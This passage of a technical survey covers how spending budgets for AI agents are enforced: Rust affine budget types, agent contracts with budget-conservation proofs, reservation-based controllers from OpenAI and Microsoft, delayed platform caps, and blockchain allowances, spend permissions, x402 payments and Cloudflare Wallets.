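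Even a single agent can't use the whole pool. In another test with Rig, an agent had 40 tasks and a limit of $0.05. It completed 22 for $0.0404, and the library refused the other 18 because the cent or so left was too little for another reservation. Khan estimates that all 40 would have cost $0.073.

### Who would benefit from the library

The affine type adds nothing to the dollar cap when a single agent makes one call at a time. Khan compared the library with a four-line Python counter using the same estimator, and neither overshot in 30 runs. Agent Contracts, a system that enforces limits at run time, did equally well in a separate comparison. The case for the type is therefore strongest in programs with several agents, where budget-sharing mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice in testing.

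Most of those programs are not written in Rust. According to Khan, none of the 21 frameworks in the catalogue is, and roughly 70 to 80% of the incidents come from Python projects. Khan's Python version marks a budget as used and raises an error if the program uses it again. This catches the mistake only when the faulty line runs, perhaps in the middle of a paid job, while the Rust compiler finds it before the program starts.

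Khan describes the type as a structural remedy for the 12 entries in which a framework had no working budget feature. That seems generous, because an ordinary counter could solve most of the problem in those frameworks, and the type doesn't help until developers adopt it. The 11 delegation cases look like a better match, although the low agreement on mechanisms leaves it uncertain how many involved a shared budget. For everything else in the catalogue, such as retry loops and oversized images, the run-time cap limits the bill but doesn't fix the fault.

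The compiler's guarantee also covers only a single running program. A company with many users typically runs copies of its agent on several servers, and Rust cannot track ownership from one server to another. If each copy starts with a budget of $1.00, five copies can spend $5.00. Khan suggests a central service that holds the real balance and lends each server a part of it, which the server would handle as an affine value. The service would need to recover its money when a server crashed or lost its connection before reporting what it had spent. Khan has a prototype of such loans but has not tested it in production.

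## Agent Contracts and per-run controllers: limits on model calls and compute

Khan's library protects a budget inside one Rust program, but most agents run in Python frameworks. A framework runs the agent's loop, so nearly every paid action passes through it, and the framework can meter these actions without relying on a compiler.

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) compared eight frameworks. They found that all eight could limit the number of turns and the running time, but they found none with a rule that keeps several agents within a shared total. They propose such a rule. Their paper opens with the $47,000 loop, which they repeat as fact.

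### The seven parts of a contract

A contract here is a record that the software around the agent enforces. Ye and Tan write it as C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). For an agent that reviews code, the parts might be:

- I, the input: the name of a repository and the number of a proposed change
- O, the output: a summary, a list of problems and a decision, with a minimum quality
- S, the skills: the tools that the agent may use
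- R, the resources: a budget for each resource
- T, the time: a start and a maximum duration
- Φ, the success criteria, each with a weight
- Ψ, the conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded

S limits the kind of action, while R and T limit quantity. R might allow 100,000 model tokens, 50 API calls, 10 iterations and $5.00. If cᵢ is the amount of resource i used so far and bᵢ its budget, the contract ends as soon as

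cᵢ ≥ bᵢ for any i

An agent therefore has to stop after its fiftieth API call, even if it has used only 20,000 model tokens. Using several limits catches more faults than using one, because a retry loop with short prompts can make hundreds of calls on few model tokens, while an oversized image can use up the model tokens in a single call.

### Dividing 100,000 model tokens

An agent that delegates work issues a contract to each sub-agent. For every resource, the sub-agents' budgets must add up to no more than the parent's:

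R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ ≤ R(parent)

Ye and Tan also hold back a reserve, typically 10–15%, for coordination and surprises. Suppose a parent has 100,000 model tokens, keeps 10,000 in reserve, and divides the other 90,000 among a researcher, an analyst and a writer. If it expects their work to be in the proportion 4 : 3 : 2, they get 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000. (A parent that cannot estimate the work can give each of them 30,000, or let them ask for what they need up to a cap.)

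When a sub-agent finishes, its unused model tokens go into a pool with the reserve, and later agents can draw on the pool.

| Stage | Model tokens used | Left in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10,000 |
| Researcher finishes and returns 15,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Analyst finishes after drawing 8,000 from the pool | 63,000 | 17,000 |
| Writer finishes | 83,000 | 17,000 |

### Seventy coding problems and fifty research topics

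In Ye and Tan's largest experiment, one agent wrote Python code and a second tested it, then approved it or asked for a revision. The agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and worked on 70 programming problems, once with a contract and once without.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on model tokens | none | 50,000 |
| Limit on iterations | 6 | 3 |
| Prompt includes the budget | no | yes |
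| Mean model tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Mean iterations | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The 90% saving is large, but it doesn't show what a cap on model tokens achieves, because the contracted runs also had half the iteration limit, a limit of six model calls and a different prompt. In fact, the cap cannot have stopped a single run. The variance of the contracted runs was 10.1 million, and one run of 50,000 among the 70 would alone have contributed

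(50,000 − 3,461)² / 70 ≈ 31 million

So the saving came from the other changes. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 model tokens, more than twice the mean, which suggests that a few very long runs account for much of the difference.

The contracted agents solved 37 of the 70 problems, and those without contracts solved 42. Chance could explain this gap (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out that the contracts lowered the success rate.

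In the delegation experiment, three agents worked in sequence to research, analyse and report on each of 50 topics. They shared 100,000 model tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. The sub-agents' budgets never added up to more than the total, which is unsurprising because the parent adds them up before any agent starts. In one run, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 model tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. Ye and Tan present this as evidence that enforcement works, and the monitor did stop a runaway agent, but only after it had exceeded its budget by 40%.

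Two smaller experiments are also hard to interpret. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with medium reasoning effort and 90 seconds solved 86%, while agents with no extended reasoning and 30 seconds solved 70%. But 26% of the 30-second runs timed out, compared with 10% of the 90-second runs. If the unsolved puzzles include these timeouts, both groups gave wrong answers to 4% of the puzzles, so the extra time may matter more than the extra reasoning. In 24 crisis-communication tasks, agents with contracts used 23% fewer tokens at similar quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

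### Why conserving budgets doesn't bound spending

The agent in the research experiment could overshoot because Ye and Tan's monitor checks only past usage. Suppose the researcher in the example has used 38,000 of its 40,000 model tokens and makes another call. If that call takes 18,000, the researcher ends at 56,000. With the analyst and the writer using their full budgets, the total is

56,000 + 30,000 + 20,000 = 106,000

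although the budgets themselves, with the reserve, still add up to exactly 100,000. Ye and Tan acknowledge that a contract can prevent the calls after an expensive one but not the expensive one itself. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of tests for chip-designing agents, describes the same weakness in its own limits on model tokens, time and tool calls.

The overshoot is small if each call is small relative to the budget. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) reports 144 runs of programs that use a model to search for better solutions to a problem. Their average overshoot was between 1.1% and 2.5%, depending on the method and model, and the worst was 8.6%. Delegation makes overshoot worse, because each sub-agent has a smaller budget and can overshoot by a call of its own.

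Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, prove a bound on actual spending, and the proof shows what the rule about budgets leaves out. Let b be an agent's budget, c the amount it uses itself, and b₁, …, bₖ the budgets it gives to sub-agents. Every agent must satisfy

c + b₁ + … + bₖ ≤ b

An agent without sub-agents then uses at most b. If each sub-agent, together with everything it delegates, stays within its own budget, then the parent and its whole branch use at most c + b₁ + … + bₖ, which is at most b. The same step applies at each level up to the top, so the whole system stays within its original budget.

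The parent's own use, c, is easy to forget. Ye and Tan's rule omits it, although a large enough reserve can cover it. In Talluri and colleagues' illustration, an orchestrator (an agent that divides up work) has 30 iterations and 100 calls and gives all of them to its three sub-agents. By the theorem, the orchestrator is then not allowed to make any calls itself.

A program can add up the budgets before the first model call, as the one by Talluri and colleagues does. But c becomes known only as the agent works, so something must still limit it during the run. Talluri and colleagues assume that every tool call has a fixed, known cost. Model calls don't have one, so for them the theorem limits only the expected cost. Reserving the highest possible cost of each call would restore the firm limit, because the proof needs only an upper bound on c.

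### Refunds after a lost reply

Even with reservations, returning unused money can break the limit. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two payments, one for each of two agents:

1. Agent B makes its payment.
2. Agent A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller waits, assumes that A has failed, and returns A's allowance to the parent.
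4. The parent gives the allowance to B, which makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through after all.

The agents have made three payments on a budget of two, although each calculation looked correct. The error is assuming that nothing happened because no response arrived.

Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until the payment service confirms the outcome. If it never does, the controller has to count the money as spent, so an unanswered request can make part of the budget permanently unavailable. The limit then holds despite crashes, repeated messages and network failures, provided every payment passes through a gateway that keeps reliable records. Khan's proposed loans to separate servers would need a similar rule.

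*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that similarly reserves the maximum before each model call, and charges that maximum if the outcome remains unclear and it has no better measurement. The system also meters processor time, memory, and data read or written, and charges each use to the agent and all its ancestors. In the 1980s, KeyKOS programs drew on a chain of meters in the same way.

### Telling a model its budget

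Software can also state the budget in the prompt and rely on the model to stay within it. Ye and Tan's contracted agents received such prompts, with figures updated during the run. This adds almost no overhead, and an agent given its limit might finish its work before a meter stops it.

Models follow such instructions loosely. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o-mini an arithmetic problem about the hours spent on activities in a week.

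| Instruction | Model tokens in the answer |
|---|---|
| Think step by step | 258 |
| The same, in fewer than 50 tokens | 86 |
| The same, in fewer than 10 tokens | 157 |

The model exceeded both limits, and it exceeded the tighter one by a larger margin. Han and colleagues call this "token elasticity" and think that a model does not follow a limit it cannot meet. A reasonable limit still saves money. When the model first estimated a budget for each question, it used 67% fewer model tokens on average, and its accuracy fell by less than three percentage points.

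Newer models still misjudge how much a task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles, research questions, software repairs and a warehouse to manage, with no limit on use. They then replayed each run, stopping at every turn to ask the same model how much more it would need. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the model underestimated more often than it overestimated. On runs that would fail, the models usually still expected success after 60% of the budget was gone. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a weak to moderate correlation between coding agents' forecasts and their actual use.

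These forecasts can still be useful. Lin and colleagues calculate that stopping a run whenever the model predicts that its task is impossible would save 28% to 64% of the model tokens on failed runs. Doing so would also end some runs that would have succeeded, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Training agents to stay within a budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tried to train two small models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to keep to a budget. The agents handled requests in simulated apps and received their total and remaining budget at every turn. Before this training, the larger model kept to its budget of model tokens in fewer than half of its runs.

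Lamb and colleagues compared ways of scoring a run during training. One scheme gives 1 point for success within the budget and 0 for any run that exceeds it. A stricter scheme gives −1 for exceeding the budget, so failing within the budget scores better than succeeding outside it. Agents trained with the stricter scheme generally kept to the budget most reliably, but they solved fewer tasks within it, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit.

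Training also led the agents to make more API calls per turn when they had fewer turns. They made about 1.9 calls per turn with a limit of ten turns, compared with about 1.5 with a limit of 32. They kept much of this skill with budgets and tasks they had not seen in training. But no scoring scheme produced perfect compliance, so an owner who needs a firm limit still needs a meter. *BudgetThinker* (2025) reports a similar improvement for single answers, after training a model to respond to reminders of its remaining budget while it writes.

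### Does a stated budget help under an enforced limit?

Even when a meter enforces a limit, telling the agent about the limit might help it use its allowance well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested this with agents that search the web for answers to hard questions. After each tool result, their Budget Tracker shows the agent how many tool calls it has used and how many remain. The software stops the run when the agent has used all its calls for any one tool.

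A larger limit did little for an ordinary agent. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro with up to 100 calls per tool, it made about 14 searches on average and answered 12.6% of the questions correctly. With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool, it answered 12.8% correctly, costing 6.8 cents per question instead of 9.9. Raising the limit to 100 with the tracker increased accuracy to 14.6%. The tracker also improved accuracy for the other two models and on the other question sets.

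Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, reached a different conclusion with a better control. Because any extra sentence in a prompt can change a model's behaviour, they compared a sentence about the budget with a placebo of similar length that said only that the task was one of a batch. An open model with 30 billion parameters repaired 136 faulty programs four times under each condition. The budget was 1,532 model tokens, enough for about two attempts.

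| Condition | Programs repaired | Mean model tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Budget enforced but not stated | 53.5% | 630 |
| Budget enforced, with the placebo sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Without enforcement, the agents used six times their budget. Enforcement lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the model tokens per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179. Telling the agents about an enforced budget seemed to help compared with not mentioning it, but the placebo sentence helped slightly more. A countdown at every turn did no better than an irrelevant line in the same place.

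The two results can both be right. A search agent with dozens of calls has to decide things like when to give up on a lead, whereas an agent with two attempts at a short program has almost nothing to plan. An agent can also count its remaining calls more easily than its tokens. But Liu and colleagues didn't use a placebo, and their tracker begins with advice on how to search with a small or a large budget, so some of the gain may come from the advice or the extra text. Nabi and colleagues tested only one placebo sentence with the stated budget, and neither study used the strongest current models.

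Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a commercial version of the countdown. A developer sets a total of at least 20,000 model tokens for a task, and the model receives a count of the tokens remaining as it works. Anthropic calls the budget a hint and warns that the model may exceed it. The `max_tokens` setting is enforced, but it limits the output of a single request.

A task budget also counts tokens differently from the bill. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 model tokens checks a program for security faults in three requests. The countdown falls by 19,000 because it counts each new piece of text once. But later requests resend the earlier conversation, so the developer's software sends about 20,800 tokens in total and receives 15,000. Together these are nearly twice the countdown's total, and the gap widens in longer runs. Anthropic recommends combining the two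 settings for a hard cap on cost, but the combination doesn't limit the number of requests, so the developer's software has to do that.

### OpenAI's per-run controller

OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) contains a short Python program that enforces a dollar budget by reservation. Its example is a customer's question about an order, with a $0.02 budget and invented prices.

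Before each request, the program asks OpenAI's counting service for the length of the input, here 1,200 model tokens. It assumes that all of them will cost the highest input rate, $8 per million, which applies to text that the provider stores for reuse. It also assumes that the answer will reach its limit of 250 model tokens at $20 per million:

(1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146

This fits within $0.02, so the program reserves the money and sends the request. The answer takes 200 model tokens, and only 500 of the input tokens turn out to cost $8 per million. Another 300 cost $4 and 400 cost $2, so the actual charge is

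(300 × $4 + 400 × $2 + 500 × $8 + 200 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0100

The program returns the unused $0.0046 to the budget, leaving $0.01. A second reply could again cost up to $0.0146, so the program doesn't request it. If the second reply had cost the same as the first, it would have used exactly the remaining budget. Still, the reservation is only about one and a half times the actual cost, much closer than with Khan's default method.

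If a request is interrupted or the usage report is missing, the program keeps the reservation and ends the run, as Zhu and Wang would require. It also requires automatic retries to be switched off, because otherwise one reservation could cover several paid attempts.

The guarantee covers only ordinary requests at the standard service level, and it depends on the developer entering the right prices. Web searches and other tools that OpenAI hosts can add charges that the program doesn't count. The program's lock works only within one Python process, so workers on several machines need a shared store that checks and reserves the budget in one step. OpenAI also warns that its project-wide spending limits may not take effect immediately.

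*BOSS* (2026) applies the same rule to model tokens instead of prices, in a program that generates several answers to a question and compares them. The program can also stop and return its current answer, so a run can end with some of its token budget unused.

### Monthly caps and TokenOps

Many companies instead set a monthly cap for a team or for an API key, the credential that identifies a customer. In an article on its TokenOps system, Microsoft argues that such a cap cannot stop a runaway agent run because the total is known only after the money is spent.

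This is too strong for caps enforced by a gateway, a server that all of a company's model requests pass through. Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* explains that its gateway compares an agent's recorded spending with a daily, weekly or monthly limit before each request. Once spending reaches the limit, the gateway refuses requests until the next period. That would stop a runaway run, but perhaps very late. Suppose an agent has $3,000 a month and a job that should cost $2 gets stuck on the first day. The job can spend nearly all of the $3,000, and the gateway then refuses the agent's other jobs for the rest of the month. So Microsoft is right that each run needs its own limit.

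Redpanda's gateway can also let spending exceed the limit. It checks past spending, so it allows the request that takes the total over the limit, as Khan also observed with the gateway LiteLLM. It also allows requests when it cannot read the budgets or the current spending, which keeps agents working during a fault but leaves the cap unenforced.

TokenOps gives every run an identifier and adds up all the calls that carry it, even when they come from different agents or programs. At about 80% of the budget, it reduces costs by switching to a cheaper model and telling the agent to answer from what it already has. If the next call could still cost more than the remaining budget, it shortens the permitted answer or halts the run. Other rules handle repeated actions, malformed tool calls and oversized results.

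Microsoft's first version passed all its tests but still went over budget. A research agent and a summarising agent ran in separate processes, and each counted its spending from zero, so a run with a $2 limit could spend $4. This is the copied-budget problem again, this time between processes. Microsoft then moved the count to a shared ledger.

By default, each process reads a local copy of the ledger and reports its spending after the call, so two agents that start calls at the same moment can together exceed the budget. A stricter mode reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a network delay and prevents overspending only if the ledger reserves the money in the same step as the read.

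In Microsoft's own test of 27 runs, TokenOps reduced the average cost from $0.068 to $0.014 and increased the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. The test was small and did not measure whether the answers were right, which Microsoft says TokenOps cannot determine.

### Snowflake's delayed enforcement

Some platforms check budgets only every few hours. *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a monthly limit in credits, Snowflake's billing unit for computing. The administrator writes a procedure that revokes access to the agent, and Snowflake runs it once spending reaches a chosen percentage of the limit. The procedure can run up to eight hours after the agent has exceeded its budget, or up to two hours with a faster option.

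If an agent uses r credits an hour and enforcement takes d hours, the overshoot can reach

r × d

An agent with a monthly limit of 10,000 credits that uses 50 an hour can overshoot by 400 credits, or 4% of the limit. If a fault raises its use to 1,000 an hour, it can overshoot by 8,000 credits, or by 2,000 with the faster option. An administrator can allow for the delay by removing access earlier, for example at 90% of the limit, but this guarantees that the total stays within the limit only if something else caps the hourly rate.

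If a user starts in CoWork, another Snowflake product, and CoWork calls the agent, Snowflake attributes the credits to CoWork rather than the agent. A budget that covers only the agent doesn't include them, so the administrator has to add CoWork to that budget or give it a separate one.

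## Token allowances and agent wallets on blockchains

Snowflake's limit takes effect late because one system counts the credits and another revokes access hours afterwards. A smart contract can update the record of a budget and move the money in a single transaction. The blockchain runs transactions one after another, so two payments can't both rely on the same outdated total.

### The ERC-20 allowance

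Agents that pay on a blockchain mostly use stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to a currency. One USDC, for example, is worth one dollar. On Ethereum, such tokens usually follow the ERC-20 standard, which Vogelsteller and Buterin (2015) proposed in *Token Standard* so that any application could handle any token in the same way. The standard also lets an owner give someone else, the spender, an allowance. The spender is often a contract, such as an exchange that has to collect the tokens a customer wants to sell.

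The token's contract stores a table of balances and a table of allowances, which has one entry for each pair of owner and spender. The owner calls `approve` to set an allowance. The spender then calls `transferFrom` with the owner, a recipient and an amount. *Understand the ERC-20 token smart contract*, a tutorial on Ethereum's website, gives code in which this function first checks that the owner's balance and the spender's allowance both cover the amount, then subtracts the amount from both and adds it to the recipient's balance.

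Suppose Alice has 500 tokens and approves Bob for 100. Bob can take 60 now and 40 next week, and any further attempt fails. If Bob instead sends three requests for 60 at the same moment, the contract runs one of them and the allowance falls to 40, so the other two fail. Khan's Python agents without a lock overspent in the same situation.

An allowance doesn't set any money aside. Alice can approve three spenders for 500 tokens each without holding 1,500, and whoever acts first gets the tokens. She can lose at most her balance or the sum of her allowances, whichever is smaller. ERC-20 doesn't restrict the recipient, so Bob can send Alice's tokens to anyone. Allowances also don't expire, so one she granted years ago and forgot still works.

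### Changing an allowance from 100 to 50

Alice now decides that 100 was too much and calls `approve` again with 50. Hgraph's *ERC-20*, a guide for developers, describes how this lets Bob take 150 tokens. Transactions are usually visible to everyone while they wait to be added to a block, so Bob can see the new approval and pay a higher priority fee to have his transfer of the original 100 processed first.

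| Step | Bob's allowance | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's new approval is waiting for a block | 100 | 0 |
| Bob takes 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Alice's new approval runs | 50 | 100 |
| Bob takes 50 | 0 | 150 |

`approve` overwrites the old allowance without accounting for what the spender has already taken, so changing an allowance from A to N can cost the owner A + N. This can happen even if the spender is honest. An agent might make a large purchase just before the change, then find a new allowance of 50 and keep buying.

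Hgraph gives two remedies. The first is to set the allowance to zero and then to 50, in separate transactions. Bob can still take 100 before the first takes effect, so Alice must check whether he has before she sends the second. If he has, she can leave the allowance at zero. If she sends both without checking, Bob can still get 150.

The other remedy is `permit`, an extension of the standard that lets the owner approve an amount by signing a message. A contract can submit the signature and collect the tokens in the same transaction, so the owner can approve the exact amount of each purchase and leave no allowance to change later. But `permit` also overwrites the old allowance, so it doesn't help an owner who uses it to change a standing one.

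Some tokens offer a third way, a function that lowers the allowance by a given amount. If Alice lowers it by 50 after Bob has taken 30, he can take only 20 more, for a total of 50. If he has already taken all 100, the subtraction fails and he gets nothing more. OpenZeppelin, whose code many tokens use, removed this function from its standard version in 2023 because it was never part of ERC-20.

### Unlimited approvals

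Each approval costs gas and interrupts the user. Many applications avoid repeated approvals by asking once for an allowance of 2²⁵⁶ − 1, the largest number the contract can store. Nobody owns that many tokens, so the owner's balance becomes the only limit.

In *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) measured how common unlimited approvals are. They collected all of the roughly 25.4 million approvals on Ethereum up to 31 July 2021, and counted an approval as unlimited if it reached the largest possible number or the token's whole supply. About 15.2 million, or 60%, were unlimited. Wang and colleagues also estimated how much users had at stake in three large stablecoins (USDC, USDT and DAI), and rated 22% of users as at high risk of theft.

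Users had little choice over how much to approve. Wang and colleagues tried 22 applications and 9 wallets, and all 22 applications asked for unlimited approval. Only 3 of the 31 interfaces explained what an approval was, and only 5 let the user change the amount. They recommend approving only what a purchase needs and spending it soon afterwards. Of the about 1.5 million cases of user behaviour they identified, 2,475 (0.2%) followed this advice.

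The study also lists eight incidents from 2020 to early 2022 in which attackers took approved tokens or could have done so. Four of them account for nearly all the reported losses:

| Platform | Loss | How the attackers got the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Badger | $120 million | They altered the website so that users approved the attackers' addresses |
| Multichain | $44.5 million | They exploited a contract that handled `permit` wrongly |
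| Furucombo | $15 million | They took control of a contract that its developers had not set up fully |
| UniCat | $0.14 million | The application was a fraud with a hidden function for taking tokens |

In three other incidents, developers exploited the flaw in their own contracts to move their users' tokens to safety. The exchange Bancor rescued about $455,000 this way, but automated traders detected the transfers and took another $135,000.

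UniCat is the clearest example of losses that a limit would have reduced. It promised returns on deposits of a token called UNI. A user with 1,000 UNI who approved and deposited exactly 100 could have lost only those 100, but an unlimited approval let UniCat take the other 900 from the user's account as well. In the Badger attack, the attackers wrote the approval request, so a limit would have helped only users who noticed the amount and changed it. Smaller approvals would therefore have prevented only part of the roughly $180 million that users lost through approvals. The data are more than five years old, and users' habits may have changed since.

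### A permission of $20 a day

An ERC-20 allowance is better suited to a single purchase than to an agent's daily purchases. For repeated spending, the owner can use a smart account, which is a contract that holds the money and accepts only requests that pass the checks in its code. In contrast, one private key controls an ordinary Ethereum account, and whoever has that key can spend everything. With a smart account, the owner keeps the main key and registers a second key for the agent, called a session key, with restrictions on its use.

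A spend permission achieves much the same by authorising a particular address to draw on the account. In Coinbase's version, the owner signs a permission that specifies the spender, the token, an amount, the length of a period, and start and end times. The money goes to the spender, who can pass it on to anyone. If the owner also wants to fix the final recipient, the smart account has to make the payment directly and check the recipient's address.

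Suppose a permission allows an agent to pay two data sellers up to 20 USDC a day, for 30 days from midnight on 1 June. When the agent asks to pay an amount a, the account checks that the permission has started and has not expired, that the token is USDC, and that the recipient is one of the two sellers. It then checks

s + a ≤ 20

where s is the amount spent so far that day. If every test succeeds, the account adds a to s and makes the transfer. At midnight s returns to zero, and any unused allowance lapses.

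If an attacker takes over the agent and the owner never notices, the most that the account can lose is

30 × $20 = $600

This is the N × m bound again, with days in place of calls. The daily figure is less strict than it looks, though. An agent that spends $20 at 23:59 and another $20 at 00:01 has spent $40 in two minutes without breaking a rule. A stretch of T days can touch one more period than T rounded up to a whole number, so an owner who needs T days to notice a theft can lose up to

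(⌈T⌉ + 1) × $20

where ⌈T⌉ means T rounded up. For two days that comes to $60. The boundary can also raise the total. If the account resets s at midnight but the permission starts at noon, its 30 days touch 31 calendar days, and the largest loss is $620.

A contract could prevent the $40 burst by adding up the payments of the last 24 hours, but it would have to store the time and amount of each one, and new storage is expensive in gas. A cheaper method refills the allowance gradually, at about 83 cents an hour up to a maximum of $20, and stores only the current amount and the time of the last change. The agent can never spend more than $20 at once. Over 24 hours it can still spend nearly $40, by using the full allowance at the start and the refill as it arrives.

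The permission also covers only USDC. If the smart account pays the gas for the agent's requests, a faulty agent can use up the account's ether on fees, so the account needs a separate cap on fees.

### A wallet with only $20 in it

The owner could instead give the agent an ordinary account of its own with $20 in it. This needs no permission check, because the token's contract already blocks transfers larger than the balance. Handing over a Move coin limits an agent in the same way. A separate account also keeps the owner's other money safe from bugs in the permission code, which can move everything in a smart account.

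How the two arrangements compare depends on who refills the wallet and when.

| Arrangement | Largest loss within minutes | Largest loss in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Permission of $20 a day | $40 | $600 |
| Wallet with $20, never refilled | $20 | $20 |
| Wallet that a program tops up to $20 every day | $40 | $600 |
| Wallet with $600 from the start | $600 | $600 |

With automatic top-ups, a prepaid wallet works like a daily spending permission. If the program adds $20 every day regardless of the balance, the wallet is worse than a daily permission, because an agent that has been idle for ten days can lose $200 at once.

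Prepaid wallets also tie up money. Fifty agents with $20 each need $1,000, even if they rarely spend it. If the fifty agents instead have permission to spend from one account holding $200, that balance limits their combined spending. However, a few busy agents can leave nothing for the others, as Khan found with a shared pool. A plain wallet also has no list of permitted recipients, so the agent can send its $20 anywhere.

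### Paying for each request with x402

Prepaid wallets fit services that charge a few cents at a time. The x402 protocol, which Coinbase created and the Linux Foundation now hosts, lets a program pay for a single web request without an account or a subscription. It takes its name from the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". Ledger Insights' *Cloudflare unveils stablecoin solution for AI agent payments* notes that payments of less than a cent become practical this way, because a card fee would be higher than the payment. An agent buying a weather forecast for two cents would go through these steps:

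1. The agent requests the forecast.
2. The server answers with the code 402, the price and instructions for payment.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment of $0.02, and the agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server, or a service working for it, checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and returns the forecast.

To pay in USDC, the agent normally signs an authorisation that specifies the payer, the recipient, the amount, an expiry time and a random number. The token's contract accepts each number only once, so the server can't collect the same payment twice.

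The agent's side has the exact price before it signs. When the price is fixed, as it is here, a meter can reserve that amount rather than an overestimate, which model calls require.

The agent's own program can make this check between steps 2 and 3. Cloudflare offers developers client software that answers 402 responses automatically and can ask a person for approval first. But if the agent's program also holds the signing key, other code in the program can sign a payment without the check. It is safer to keep the key in a separate wallet service that signs only payments within the limit. A smart account or a prepaid balance can also stop the payment when it reaches the blockchain in step 4. The seller can't enforce the agent's total budget, because it knows only its own sales.

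To enforce a spending limit, a wallet service has to count payments when it signs them. Suppose the limit is $1.00 and an agent requests ten datasets at once, at $0.20 each. If the service counts only payments that have reached the blockchain, it may sign all ten and commit $2.00. If it reserves $0.20 for each signature, it stops after five.

The expiry time helps when a reply gets lost. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, an unanswered request can lock up part of a budget forever. Once an x402 authorisation expires, the token's contract rejects it. The wallet can then confirm on the blockchain that no payment was made and safely release the reservation.

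Payment may also come much later than the request. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* proposes a deferred scheme that would leave time for disputes and combine many small charges into one payment. Until that payment is made, the blockchain has no record of what the agent owes, so the wallet service would have to keep the running total.

### Cloudflare Wallets

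In the summer of 2026, Cloudflare announced products for both sides of such a sale. Sellers can use its Monetization Gateway to charge for web pages, data and software tools through x402. Buyers are to use Cloudflare Wallets, which Papper, in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, describes as having two levels. A person puts stablecoins into an Account Wallet and creates a Virtual Wallet for each agent, with three possible limits:

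- an allowance, such as $100 a week
- a list of permitted sellers
- a maximum size for a single payment

An agent that reaches its limit can ask for more, and a person with authority over the Account Wallet can raise the limit or make a one-time deposit. Papper argues that a firm cap gives agents more freedom because an owner has less reason to watch an agent that can lose only $10, which is still enough to try many services that cost a few cents each.

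Virtual Wallets are meant to work through API keys, which suggests that Cloudflare's own servers will enforce the limits. If so, the owner has to trust Cloudflare, just as the owner of a smart account has to trust its code. Papper also doesn't say whether a Virtual Wallet will hold its own money or only draw on the Account Wallet. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the spending limits and the list of sellers are optional. The default setting will probably matter a lot, because few users changed, or could change, the default for ERC-20 approvals.

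None of this could be used at launch. Users could only reserve a handle, a name under which an agent can identify itself to sellers, and some people soon complained that strangers had taken their company's name. According to Cloudflare's documentation of 19 August, a handle can't yet send, receive or hold funds, and reserving one doesn't guarantee access to a wallet later.

The seller's side has developed faster. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) reports that companies such as Ceramic.ai and Stocktwits were using the gateway to charge agents by 30 September. According to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*, the test was open only to selected buyers and sellers in the United States, and Cloudflare planned wide availability by early 2027. Grigera Naón also writes that agents can already spend from a linked wallet. Cloudflare's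 summaries of its posts contradict this, because they include the September test of the gateway but still describe how the wallets "will provide" payments.

### Limits on a sequence of payments

Of the three limits, only the allowance takes earlier payments into account, because it is a running total for the period. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* criticises all three for checking each payment separately, with no rule about how payments relate to one another, which is right except about the total. For example, with an allowance of $100 a week and a maximum of $5 per payment, an agent can buy the same $5 dataset twenty times from a permitted seller.

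InfoQ gives examples of rules that companies might want instead. An agent might need approval before its first purchase from a new seller, or be forbidden to pay two sellers for the same thing within an hour. A monitor of the kind Schneider described could enforce both rules, because each depends only on past payments and the next one. The first is easy to enforce because the wallet only needs a record of the sellers it has paid. The second also requires information about what each payment buys, but a blockchain transfer shows only the sender, the recipient and the amount. A signed mandate that describes the purchase could supply this information.

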